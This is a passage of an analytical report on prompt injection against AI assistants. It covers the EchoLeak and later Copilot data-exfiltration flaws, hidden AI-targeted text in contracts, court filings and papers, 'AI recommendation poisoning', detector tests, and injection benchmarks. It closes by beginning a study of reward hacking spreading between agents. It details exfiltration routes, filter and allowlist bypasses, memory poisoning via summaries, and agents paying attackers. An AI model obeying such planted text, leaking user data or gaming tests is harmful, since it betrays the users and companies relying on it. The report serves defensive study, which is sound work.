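The attack didn't need a click if it used an image. Copilot's filter was also supposed to remove images from outside addresses, but it had the same gap, so an image written in the less common notation stayed in the answer.

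The last safeguard let the browser load pictures on Copilot's page only from websites on a list. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft Teams was, and one Teams service would fetch any address it received. The browser sent its request to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the victim to accept an invitation to an unfamiliar site.

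The email also contained an instruction not to cite it, and Copilot complied. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken picture.

No update will make the classifier catch every phrasing, but the other three safeguards were ordinary programs, and programmers can find and close the gaps in them.

### "LLM scope violation" and the user's permissions

Ravia calls the central trick an "LLM scope violation", in which an outsider's instructions make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's consent. In EchoLeak, the instructions came in a stranger's email and the trusted data was the company's own documents. The model acts as Hardy's confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority.

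In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a comment on the report of the same title, Willison (2025) saw no need for a new term because prompt injection has always worked this way. Ravia defends the term on the grounds that a narrow name helps people build a narrow protection, as happened with certain memory errors in older software. Willison is right that the pattern is old, but the term does suggest a rule a system could enforce, which is that text from outside may not direct the use of data from inside. Enforcing it would require origin labels, which a later section covers.

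Copilot searches with the permissions of the person using it, so the files at risk depended on who received the email. A trainee's Copilot might expose a few project files, while a finance director's might expose the payroll. EchoLeak could take only what was in the model's context at that moment: the conversation so far, the material Copilot had just retrieved, and details such as the user's name. But employees ask about many things over the months, so almost any file they could open might eventually be exposed.

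### Microsoft's fix

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had begun to fix it by April and finished in May with a change on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Both Aim Labs and Microsoft published details of the flaw on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

He also believes that company administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack. If so, customers depended entirely on Microsoft for protection during those four months.

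Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use, not that criminals used it. Leaks through pictures were already known. *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, traces them to a flaw in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Microsoft was the first company to fix the problem, and the makers of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and many other products followed. Ravia's narrower claim to be first is that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at the hostile text or could take only certain kinds of data.

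### Four more leaks

Varonis, which sells data security, found the next three leaks in this sequence, and Cato AI Labs found the fourth. Copilot Personal, the consumer product, is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot, but news reports have sometimes confused the two.

| Leak | Product | What the victim did | What the attacker could read | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked Copilot a question | The conversation and whatever Copilot had retrieved | May 2025 |
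| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | Name, location, past chats, saved memories, file access history | 13 January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Clicked a link | Email, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | By 4 June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Clicked a link | Connected Gmail, Google Drive, calendar and OneDrive, plus chats and memories | 18 August 2026 |
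| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked Copilot a question | Work emails, chats and files | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

Unlike EchoLeak, Varonis's three attacks began with a link. Many AI services accept links that contain a question, which appears already typed when the page opens. An attacker could put instructions there instead. The link led to a real Microsoft page, and Copilot treated the instructions as the user's own request. A filter that inspects emails and documents would not catch such an attack, because no hostile document is involved.

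Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes how an attacker could extract data through Copilot's ability to open web pages. Copilot removed personal data from a web address before opening it, but only on the first attempt. In a test, Copilot deleted a secret phrase from the first request but sent it in the second. The attacker's server could then reply with new instructions based on the data it had just received, and the exchange continued after the user closed the tab. Brodt and colleagues call this stage command and control.

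Windows Central (2026) reported that Microsoft learned of the flaw in August 2025, so the fix took about five months. Users of Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected.

SearchLeak, like EchoLeak, used a picture to send out the stolen data. Copilot had a safeguard that turned web code in an answer into harmless plain text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while the model was still writing it, so it requested the picture before the safeguard ran. The list of permitted websites also failed to stop the leak, because it included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose image search would fetch an address given to it.

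The attack described in Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) stole an email's subject line, which can contain a login code. SearchLeak gave the attacker more control than EchoLeak because the attacker wrote the search and did not have to wait for the employee to ask about something valuable. The attacker could reach anything that the employee could open and Copilot had indexed.

Microsoft's official advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical but scores it only 6.5 out of 10, partly because the victim has to click. It records a complete fix on Microsoft's side and no known exploitation.

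**CoSnitch.** In this third attack, a link could still fill in a question, but the user normally had to press Enter. Varonis's researchers kept asking Copilot why a link could not run a question by itself, and its answers revealed an undocumented setting that let a link do so. Once the question ran, Copilot searched the victim's connected accounts and opened a web address that contained the results. *CoSnitch* (Varonis, 2026) reports that the test retrieved a password from an email, and that encoding the data helped it get past filters that look for passwords. The researchers also used a web page to plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory, much as Måløy had.

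Ars Technica's *Microsoft Copilot reveals secret input that allowed it to be hacked* named Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise as the target, apparently by mistake. Varonis names Copilot Personal, Microsoft lists the affected product as "Copilot Web", and the United Nations University also describes the consumer version. Companies still had some exposure, because an employee can connect an account containing work material to a personal Copilot.

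Microsoft took about eight months to fix CoSnitch. Its advisory credits three people, including a Microsoft employee, so people outside Varonis could evidently find the flaw too. The advisory records no known exploitation.

On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs, the team that had found EchoLeak, described three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, known as ReLeak. Each began with an email that the user did not have to open and that Copilot retrieved when the user asked for something else. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image's address, a link in a saved file, or code. A documented block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox failed. Microsoft had fixed all three flaws by mid-November, and Cato knows of no real-world attacks that used them.

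This was research, although the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, refers to a "campaign" to steal data, which sounds like the work of criminals. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the research team's verdict that "too little progress has been made". The team's employer sells a remedy, but the team had grounds for the complaint because it had broken the same product in the same general way twice.

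### Is closing the exits one by one working?

Microsoft closed every exit in the table, and customers did not need to do anything because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers. That is a better result than for the Word worm, which still worked when Måløy published. No theft through any of the five leaks is known, but one could have gone unnoticed because a request for a picture looks like normal traffic. Varonis points out that CoSnitch's requests looked the same as Copilot's ordinary visits to web pages.

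But new exits keep appearing, including several outside the table:

- In October 2025 a researcher got data out through diagrams that Microsoft 365 Copilot drew after summarising a hostile spreadsheet, as Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reported.
- Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, described an agent that could email its own user without approval. Pictures in those emails could leak links for downloading the user's files.
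- Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, used a malicious document to open a live channel into a user's Copilot session. The attacker could ask questions and read the answers. Lahav works for Rubrik, another data-security company.

The number of findings partly reflects how many researchers study Copilot, so it does not prove that the product is getting less safe. Stronger evidence is that the same kind of flaw appeared twice. EchoLeak got past the list of permitted websites through a Microsoft service that would fetch any address, and a year later SearchLeak did the same through Bing, which was already on the list that Ravia published in June 2025. That list had fewer than thirty distinct entries, and checking each one might have revealed the second hole before Varonis found it.

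Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) compares such fixes to putting a rail around a dangerous bend when the road itself needs rebuilding. The comparison suits the injection classifier but seems too pessimistic about the routes by which data can leave, because Microsoft could block them all by default and open only those it has examined.

### Removing one of three conditions

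Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. If any one is missing, the theft fails. Data can leave by routes other than a picture or a link. The ServiceNow demonstration used the attacker's own ticket, and Morris II used ordinary replies. The three conditions apply only to theft. Måløy's Word document could halve a company's revenue figures without sending any data out.

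Only Microsoft can close the routes through which Copilot could send data out. It could block all outside pictures, remove from the permitted list every service that fetches addresses on request, and finish its checks before the browser displays anything. Reddy and Gujral also suggest asking the user before Copilot contacts an outside address, which would help only if such requests were rare.

Customers have some control over whether Copilot uses untrusted text. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft has introduced options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some situations. They propose that Copilot answer from internal sources unless the user asks for outside material, and they argue that EchoLeak would then "fail by design". Their table of defences contradicts this, because it lists the measure as unable to stop theft that requires no click. The table deserves little weight,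 since they describe its entries as test results in one place and say elsewhere that they ran no experiments. The argument in the text is sounder, because the model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives.

Leaving out outside email is inconvenient for people who work with outsiders. A procurement officer, for example, often needs the vendor's email and the company's own budget in the same answer. She could have Copilot summarise the email in a session without internal files and do the comparison herself, but that is slower. Leaving out outside email would also do nothing against the three link attacks, and the usual advice to check where a link leads is little help because these links lead to Microsoft. Microsoft can stop these attacks by making sure that a question from a link never runs until the user has read it and pressed Enter.

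A company has the most control over the private data. It can limit what each employee's Copilot can search, which a later section covers, and disconnect accounts that nobody uses. These steps reduce the loss from every leak in the table and from those nobody has found yet, though they don't stop a theft. Since researchers have found a new way to get data out every few months, a company should take these steps first and treat Microsoft's next fix as a second layer of protection.

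## Vendor documents and contracts written to influence the AI that reads them

The researchers who got data out of Copilot took the role of outsiders who had no dealings with the company. A vendor has a good reason to send documents, and it gains from a favourable summary even if the AI leaks no data and changes no records. A company that can keep strangers' emails out of Copilot's answers still has to let the AI read a vendor's contract in order to review it.

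Nobody has publicly documented a loss from a poisoned vendor contract. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (Heimann, Taylor and Jacob, 2026) reports that few injections have been documented in real contracts. A loss could also go unnoticed, because a summary slanted by a vendor looks much like an ordinary AI mistake. Most of the evidence therefore comes from related settings, such as academic peer review and the courts.

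### Hidden orders and hidden requests

A vendor can hide white text in a contract, as Måløy did in a Word file. The closest experiments concern research papers, whose authors, like vendors, want a good verdict from an AI reader. In mid-2025, people found more than a dozen papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to write only positive reviews. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested such an instruction on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model still listed the papers' weaknesses, and it gave high ratings with or without the hidden text.

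The Polish lawyer Robert Nogacki summarises the team's fuller results in *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing*, an essay from his law firm, Kancelaria Skarbiec. Across 240 trials, the blunt orders had no measurable effect on the ratings. The researchers then hid a polite request for acceptance and high scores, preceded by a marker like those chat systems use to show where the user's words begin. GPT-4o's average rating for 26 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected rose from 7.93 to 9.79 out of 10.

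The request worked and the order didn't, probably because the request fitted the task and looked like the user's own words. Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion would lead us to expect this. In February 2026, the researchers warned GPT-5.2 in the prompt not to follow any instructions in the paper, but the hidden request still raised the average from 7.30 to 9.82.

But the attack failed when the reviewer asked for a negative review. So a procurement officer may get a more reliable answer by asking an assistant for reasons not to sign than by asking for a general assessment, though nobody appears to have tested this on contracts.

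Job applicants have much the same motive as vendors. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden injections. More than 90% of those injections were false facts, such as invented skills or jobs, rather than instructions to the AI. If vendors behave similarly, a company should expect invented certificates more often than instructions.

### Contractual steganography

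Steganography means hiding one message inside another. In December 2025, Nogacki proposed the term "contractual steganography" for legal wording that a drafter chooses to make an AI misjudge a contract without a human reader noticing anything odd. The wording is visible to anyone and correct as it stands.

Suppose a vendor limits its liability to three months' fees and adds that this limit reflects the balanced allocation of risk customary in the industry. An experienced lawyer skips that claim as padding, but an AI may treat it as evidence that the limit is normal. A drafter could also cite a real legal authority that has nothing to do with the clause, or begin a long clause with a favourable description of it.

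Nogacki acknowledges that nobody has measured the effect in contracts and that it remains his hypothesis. He relies on experiments with related tasks:

- Chen and colleagues asked models to pick the better of two answers, then added a fake reference to the weaker one. Claude 3 Opus changed its preference in 70% of cases, GPT-4 in 66% and GPT-4o in 32%. Human judges did so in 37%.
- Malhotra and Dawar gave models 100 decisions of India's Supreme Court. A legally irrelevant appeal to authority changed the verdict in 37% of cases for a Grok model and 33% for Llama 4.
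- Verma found that models caught at least 93% of citations to cases that did not exist. When a citation in a court opinion named a real case but the wrong page, they caught only 37–61%.

This evidence is only suggestive. The models in the first experiment are old, and one of them resisted the fake reference slightly better than people did. The second study is a small workshop paper about verdicts.

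In the first experiment, the fake reference changed GPT-4's choice in 40% of cases when the two answers were close in quality, but in only 4–9% when they clearly differed. Such wording in a contract would probably not make an outrageous clause look fair, but it could change the rating of a liability limit that is slightly too low.

Much of this wording is also ordinary in contracts. Vendors called their terms standard long before anyone used AI to review contracts, and often the terms are standard. A filter that rejected such phrases would reject a large share of honest contracts, and a court would struggle to tell whether a vendor meant to manipulate the AI or was just using customary language.

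### From the summary to the next negotiation

The example of the manufacturer in the first section can show how a slanted summary spreads. In this version, the scheduling vendor's contract contains the low liability limit and a sentence calling it customary.

1. The procurement assistant summarises the liability terms as "in line with industry standard".
2. An officer copies this into the risk register, the company's list of known risks, and rates the contract low-risk.
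3. Company rules send only medium- and high-risk contracts to the legal department, so a manager approves this one without a lawyer.
4. A year later, another assistant prepares the renewal. It retrieves the register entry and reports that the company has already accepted the limit as standard, so the negotiator argues about the price instead.

By the fourth step, the vendor's description of its own clause has become the company's assessment through semantic laundering. Correcting the summary afterwards would not undo the approval or reopen the first year's terms.

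*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, tested something close to the second step. An agent assessed vendors, and the attacker controlled one answer in a questionnaire. The attack succeeded if the agent entered a security score of at least 70 in the vendor's record. This happened in 7 of 15 attempts with a Gemini model, and in none of 15 with Claude Opus or with GPT-5.4.

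The choice of model evidently matters a lot, but zero successes in 15 attempts is weak evidence that a model resists the attack, since a true success rate of nearly 20% could still produce that result. In a related test, the attacker wrote a vendor's email and tried to get the agent to rate it safe. Claude Opus failed that test once and Gemini twice. An invoice meant to trigger an order of more than 10,000 units did not work on any of the three models.

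### "Summarize with AI" buttons

A vendor can also try to influence an AI assistant before anyone gives the assistant a contract to read. Many websites now have a button that offers to summarise the page. It opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already typed in, through the same kind of link that Varonis used against Copilot. In the cases that Microsoft described in February 2026, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant saves that instruction as a memory, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user asks it to compare vendors. Microsoft calls this "AI recommendation poisoning".

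Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses rather than criminals, and one was a security vendor. Free tools let a website owner add such a button with almost no work, and their makers advertise them as a way to get AI assistants to cite the site more often.

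These were real attempts, so they are good evidence that ordinary businesses will try to bias an AI's advice, though only weak evidence that it works. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether anybody bought something as a result. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Microsoft's story of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud vendor is invented.

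The number of companies could be higher, because an email search misses any button whose link nobody emailed. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since its post includes ready-made searches for its Defender security software.

A procurement team can check for the problem with little effort. Before asking an assistant to compare vendors, the user can review its saved memories and delete any that look unfamiliar. Security staff can search emails and chats for AI assistant links that contain words such as "remember" or "authoritative", although a vendor who knows about the search can evade it by using other words.

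### Two court filings with hidden text

The best-documented cases of one party hiding text from another come from courts, and both date from 2026.

The first is the Brazilian case mentioned earlier, an ordinary employment claim in Parauapebas. The two lawyers used white text to instruct any AI to contest the petition only superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever command it received. The labour courts' AI tool, Galileu, warned its user about the passage and excluded it from processing, according to a statement from the tool's makers in the AI Incident Database's *Galileo* (2026). The judge then examined the text himself before deciding how to respond.

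On 12 May the judge fined the two lawyers jointly. The fine was 10% of the claim's value, or about R$84,250 (roughly US$16,000), according to Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, an article for a Brazilian bar association. He also reported the lawyers to the bar. Brazilian law normally leaves punishing lawyers to the bar, but the judge held that this protection does not cover sabotage of the court.

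The hidden text may have been meant more for an AI drafting the defence than for the judge, since only a defendant contests a petition. Zeller, in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, quotes the court's finding that the lawyers were targeting any AI used "by the opposing party or by the court itself". A company that receives a contract from its counterparty is in the same position as the opposing party here. The defendant never responded to the claim, so there was no defence for an AI to weaken.

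The second case is Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, in Connecticut. Matthew Elliott, who had no lawyer, hid instructions in tiny white text in motions he filed in July. They directed any AI reading the motions to agree with the filing and help reverse a decision the court clerk had made against him. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, report that Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper. White text can't be read on a printed page, so somebody must then have opened the electronic file.

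Elliott said he was auditing whether the court used AI. Judge Spader did not believe him, partly because Elliott kept hiding messages after receiving notice of the hearing. Berman (2026) recounts in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* that the judge withdrew Elliott's permission to file electronically but let the case continue. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text affected no ruling, but the judge wrote that the attempt itself was wrong.

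Neither court found that the text had misled an AI. In 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reporters gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against him and, when asked, replied that it had noticed the instruction and ignored it. One test proves little, and a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable, but the result is consistent with peer review, where blunt orders also failed.

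Lee and Wood (2026), in *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One*, compare the two cases with a December 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor on Vincent, an AI assistant for lawyers. PromptArmor disguised its text as a witness's quotation in a document. When a user asked Vincent for the document's quotations, a false login page appeared over the chat and could collect the user's password. The damage was greater than in the other two cases because Vincent's answers could display working web content. vLex, the company behind Vincent, fixed the flaw.

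### Detectors that flag almost every contract

A company could use a detector to screen contracts for planted text before its AI reviews them. Heimann and colleagues tested eleven detectors, all small models that anyone can download, on 683 commercial contracts and on CUAD, a public collection of 510. To measure detection, they added hostile instructions to 60 contracts from each collection. The table shows some of the results, along with those for two Claude models prompted to do the same job. The last column shows how reliably each detector scored a tampered contract above its clean original, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

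| Detector | False alarms, commercial contracts | False alarms, CUAD | Telling tampered from clean, commercial contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 0.68 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.6% | 0.37 |
| Horizon Labs | 15.4% | 11.8% | 0.90 |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 0.70 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (small) | 0% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

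Contracts are full of instructions, such as what the supplier must deliver and when, so a detector that mistakes instructions for attacks will flag nearly every contract. The small Prompt Guard raised no false alarms because it flagged almost nothing. Horizon Labs' detector looks better, but it also reacted strongly to harmless additions, so it was partly detecting edits of any kind.

To find the cause, the researchers wrote 504 sentences that varied style and purpose separately. Most detectors responded to style. Adding a stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions raised several detectors' scores by almost the full range, while a harmful purpose on its own made little difference. The best of the eleven detectors flagged harmful sentences 28 percentage points more often than harmless ones in the same style, compared with 98 points for Opus.

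Opus is expensive to run on every contract, so the researchers also had the cheaper Haiku read everything and Opus check only what Haiku flagged. On the commercial contracts, this caught 90% of the hostile instructions with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost of Opus alone. Judging by the reported percentages, the Claude models seem to have been tested on only 60 clean contracts from each collection, so the true false-alarm rate could still be a few percent.

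The researchers work for Ivo AI, which sells AI contract review, and their results favour the large models that such products use. They measured only whether a detector flagged the planted text, not whether an AI contract reviewer would have followed it.

They also tried a second kind of text, which claims authority or asserts a fact instead of giving an order. None of the eleven detectors could identify it, and the Claude models identified it only some of the time. The false security clearance in the first section's example is this kind of text, and so is most of what job applicants hide in their résumés.

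### Terms that forbid hidden text

Nogacki proposes a contract clause in which each side states whether it reads documents with AI, agrees to treat the other's documents as untrusted, and promises not to include content addressed to automated systems. He says such clauses are rare today.

A contract clause binds the vendor only after signature, but the vendor would manipulate the review before then. A company should therefore ban such manipulation in its tender rules or in the confidentiality agreement that the parties sign first. The ban should cover all hidden text, not only hidden instructions, because hidden false claims are probably more common.

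Such a term is easy to enforce against white text, because the file is the proof. Sagin advises keeping the original file unconverted when something looks suspicious. The term would do little against contractual steganography, which doesn't hide any text. A separate promise that the vendor's factual statements are true would at least cover an invented certificate or a security review that never happened.

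Existing law may help a company whose AI was deceived. Nogacki argues that deceiving a company's AI is like deceiving its interpreter. US law can hold a person liable for a lie told to a third party if the liar expected that party to pass it on, and he sees no reason why this shouldn't apply when the third party is an AI. Bush and Gray name fraud, unfair competition and computer-access laws as possible grounds for a claim. No court seems to have ruled on any of these arguments in a case about a contract. The company would have to show that the false summary led it to sign, so it should keep the summary as well as the file.

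Company policies on AI often don't address the risk of somebody tampering with what the AI reads. Judge Spader found this gap in his own court's rules, which do require people to check what an AI produces. Lee and Wood see the same gap in most AI policies and recommend checking documents on arrival. They also suggest asking suppliers of AI tools what they remove from an uploaded file, what they flag, and where they record it.

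### Comparing what people see with what the AI gets

Software can check documents for hidden text when they arrive. Bush and Gray recommend a program that renders each page as a person would see it, compares this with the text a computer extracts from the file, and flags anything that appears only in the extracted text. They advise treating a flag as a reason to inspect the document rather than as proof of manipulation, because scanned documents also contain invisible text.

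Another method is to give the AI only the text that is visible on the page. Thomson Reuters' *When a filing says one thing to the judge* explains that the company's legal assistant, CoCounsel, reads Word and PDF files by optical character recognition, which turns a picture of the page into text, so white words on a white page never reach the model. The company is promoting its own product, but the method is sound for this purpose. Optical character recognition can misread a digit, which matters in a price schedule, and it may still pick up very pale text. Elliott, discussing his punishment, told 404 Media that faint grey text could survive printing and scanning.

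Both methods are better than telling the AI in the prompt to ignore instructions in the document. The test on GPT-5.2 found no benefit from doing this, although Sagin calls it simple but effective. Neither method affects wording that everyone can see.

### Which clauses a person should read

When the wording meant to influence the AI is visible, a company depends on its human readers to catch it, but they use the AI because they cannot read everything closely. Nogacki suggests starting with the clauses that the AI rated best and those that are longer than they need to be. He also advises asking the AI narrow questions. If it lists every event in which the buyer cannot recover the price, somebody can check that list against the clause, which is not possible with a general risk rating.

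His more ambitious proposal is a second version of the contract that contains only definitions, rights, duties, limits and deadlines. The AI rates both versions, and a large difference suggests that the padding influenced the first rating. The test is clever but unproven. A lawyer has to prepare the short version. A model can also rate the same text differently on different days, so the company would have to run each version several times.

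For most purchases, a short fixed list of terms for a person to read seems more practical. A company can require that someone always read the original wording on liability, price changes, renewal and termination, and that no AI summary lower a contract's risk rating until they have. In the renewal example, someone would then have read the three-month limit before the manager gave approval.

The list should also include any sentence about what the buyer itself has done. Careful reading would not expose the false security clearance, so somebody has to ask the security team.

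## How often models obey poisoned content and pass it on

A poisoned contract does nothing if the AI that reads it ignores the planted text, and current models differ widely in how often they ignore it. In November 2026, PromptArmor published FrontierBreach, a benchmark that tested 22 models on the same office tasks with attacks added. The attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 in 91.4% of cases and against Gemini 4 Carbon in 2.4%.

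### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor started with GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks. In one scenario, an agent must analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy. PromptArmor then used a software pipeline to add poisoned input to the tasks, using attack patterns its researchers had discovered. The attacker's aims include stealing data, running ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) and changing a system without permission.

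PromptArmor uses what it calls deterministic verification to check whether an attack succeeded. The term usually means that a program looks for a fixed sign of success, such as stolen data arriving at the attacker's address, so no second AI has to judge whether the model misbehaved. This gives consistent results for attacks that end in a definite action, but it would be hard to use for scoring a summary that slightly favours a vendor.

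| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

Across the original 21 models, which exclude Gemini 4 Carbon, the average was 34.9%. That average weights all models equally, even though companies use some much more than others, so a company learns more from the row for its own model. The order at the top is uncertain because the intervals for Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap, but the gap between these models and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be chance.

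The percentages are all consistent with 210 runs per model. PromptArmor's k=5 probably means five attempts at each case, which would make 42 cases. If so, Gemini 4 Carbon failed five times, possibly all on the same case. Repeated attempts at one case are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the printed intervals.

All the models ran at medium effort. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts, so the rates could differ at other settings. PromptArmor sells AI risk services, so it benefits from alarming figures and from its claim that other benchmarks understate the danger. But the results for the best models are not very alarming, which makes the ranking easier to believe.

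Even with a low success rate per document, an attacker who sent 100 different poisoned documents to a company using Gemini 4 Carbon would have about a 91% chance of at least one success if every attempt were independent. The real chance would be lower because one attacker's attempts tend to resemble one another.

### Why other tests give other numbers

Dingeto and Leeney (2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 215 scenarios involving services such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira. Without a protective filter, attacks succeeded 32% to 81% of the time. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) reported that all eight models they tested failed most of the 147 workplace scenarios. In *LivePI*, by contrast, attacks on five models succeeded 10.7% to 29.6% of the time overall, although attacks through a group chat succeeded every time. The first two teams work for StackOne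 and Alice, companies that sell services for AI systems.

The tests differed in their tasks as well as their models. In Dingeto and Leeney's scenarios, the user has not made clear what the agent may do, so obeying the planted text may look like mere helpfulness. A test full of such cases will give higher rates of obedience than one full of obvious theft. These figures are useful for comparing models within one test, but rates from different tests are barely comparable.

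People who can keep trying also find weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks misses. Dziemian (2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several AI developers. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. The participants also had to keep the user from noticing. The research paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), points out that users tend to see only an agent's final answer, so a company cannot rely on its staff to report successful attacks.

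Researchers also have to decide what counts as obeying. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), whose authors work for the security vendor Operant AI, counts an attack as successful only if the model's response follows the planted instruction in substance. A response that quotes the instruction, translates it or warns about it does not count. This rule is sensible for one system, but it misses one way injections spread. A summary that quotes an injection to warn the reader still contains it, and another AI may read that summary next.

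Noticing an attack does not always prevent it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment on Qwen3-8B, a small model, in which a detector flagged 634 steps that contained an injection. In 47% of those steps, the model mentioned the risk but took no defensive action.

### Does poison survive a summary?

Planted text may survive when a model summarises it. *When AI Remembers Too Much* gave an early demonstration in October 2025. It was published by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. The team built a travel assistant on Amazon's Bedrock service and turned on its memory, which can keep information for up to a year. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and Bedrock adds the summary to the assistant's standing instructions for later sessions.

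The attack began when a user asked the assistant to read a web page about national parks. The page contained hidden instructions for the model that would later summarize the session. Unit 42 added false markers to the page to make the instructions seem to be outside the conversation and to come from the system's developer. The assistant answered the question normally, but the summary written at the end of the session included the instructions under an invented heading, as though they were one of the user's goals. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and silently sent the details to the attacker.

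So the summary made text from a web page part of the assistant's own instructions, which gave it more authority. Unit 42 gave no success rate and had left Amazon's protective filters off. Amazon replied that turning them on protects against this attack, and the researchers agreed that doing so can mitigate this particular attack.

*LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, November 2026) provides better measurements. When a long session approaches the limit of what a model can read at once, many agents replace the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. The researchers gave Claude Code banking tools and planted an instruction to pay an attacker's account. The summary kept the account number in 19 of 20 live sessions, but it recorded the payment as an instruction that the agent had declined, which made the number much less dangerous. Two OpenAI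 models similarly marked the injected account or address as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries where they kept one.

The warnings mostly disappeared when the attacker wrote plain data instead of an instruction. In one test, the user stated her landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number but no instructions. After compaction, she asked the agent to pay the rent.

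A separate program decided which payments to allow. It was supposed to base its decision on the user's words, but compaction had replaced them with the summary. Given the summary, the program allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). With a newer model running the program, the rate was 59%. When the researchers gave the program the user's words, it never allowed the payment.

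These rates measure how often permission was granted, not how often theft occurred. When Fei and colleagues let an agent act on the permission, it completed the transfer in 33 of 80 sessions. They assembled the system themselves, so the figures do not describe any one commercial product.

Small differences in how a summary presented the attacker's account or address had a large effect on how often the program approved it. Among summaries that kept the account or address, the program added it to its list of permitted actions in 349 of 536 cases without a warning word, but in only 7 of 230 with one. The summarising instructions in the coding agent OpenHands led to summaries that listed the payment as unfinished work. Those in Google's Gemini CLI led to summaries that recorded it as blocked, and the program then approved the account far less often. Longer sessions generally did not remove the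 account number.

This is a problem for a company whose staff copy summaries between systems by hand, because an officer who pastes only the useful lines into a ticket could easily keep the account number and drop the warning.

A summary can also introduce a false rule when nobody is attacking. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examines the summaries that agents write for themselves mid-task and the policies those summaries add without support in the source. So if a company finds an unexplained approval in a digest, an outsider did not necessarily plant it.

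### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that picked up bad behaviour from one another with no outside attacker. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

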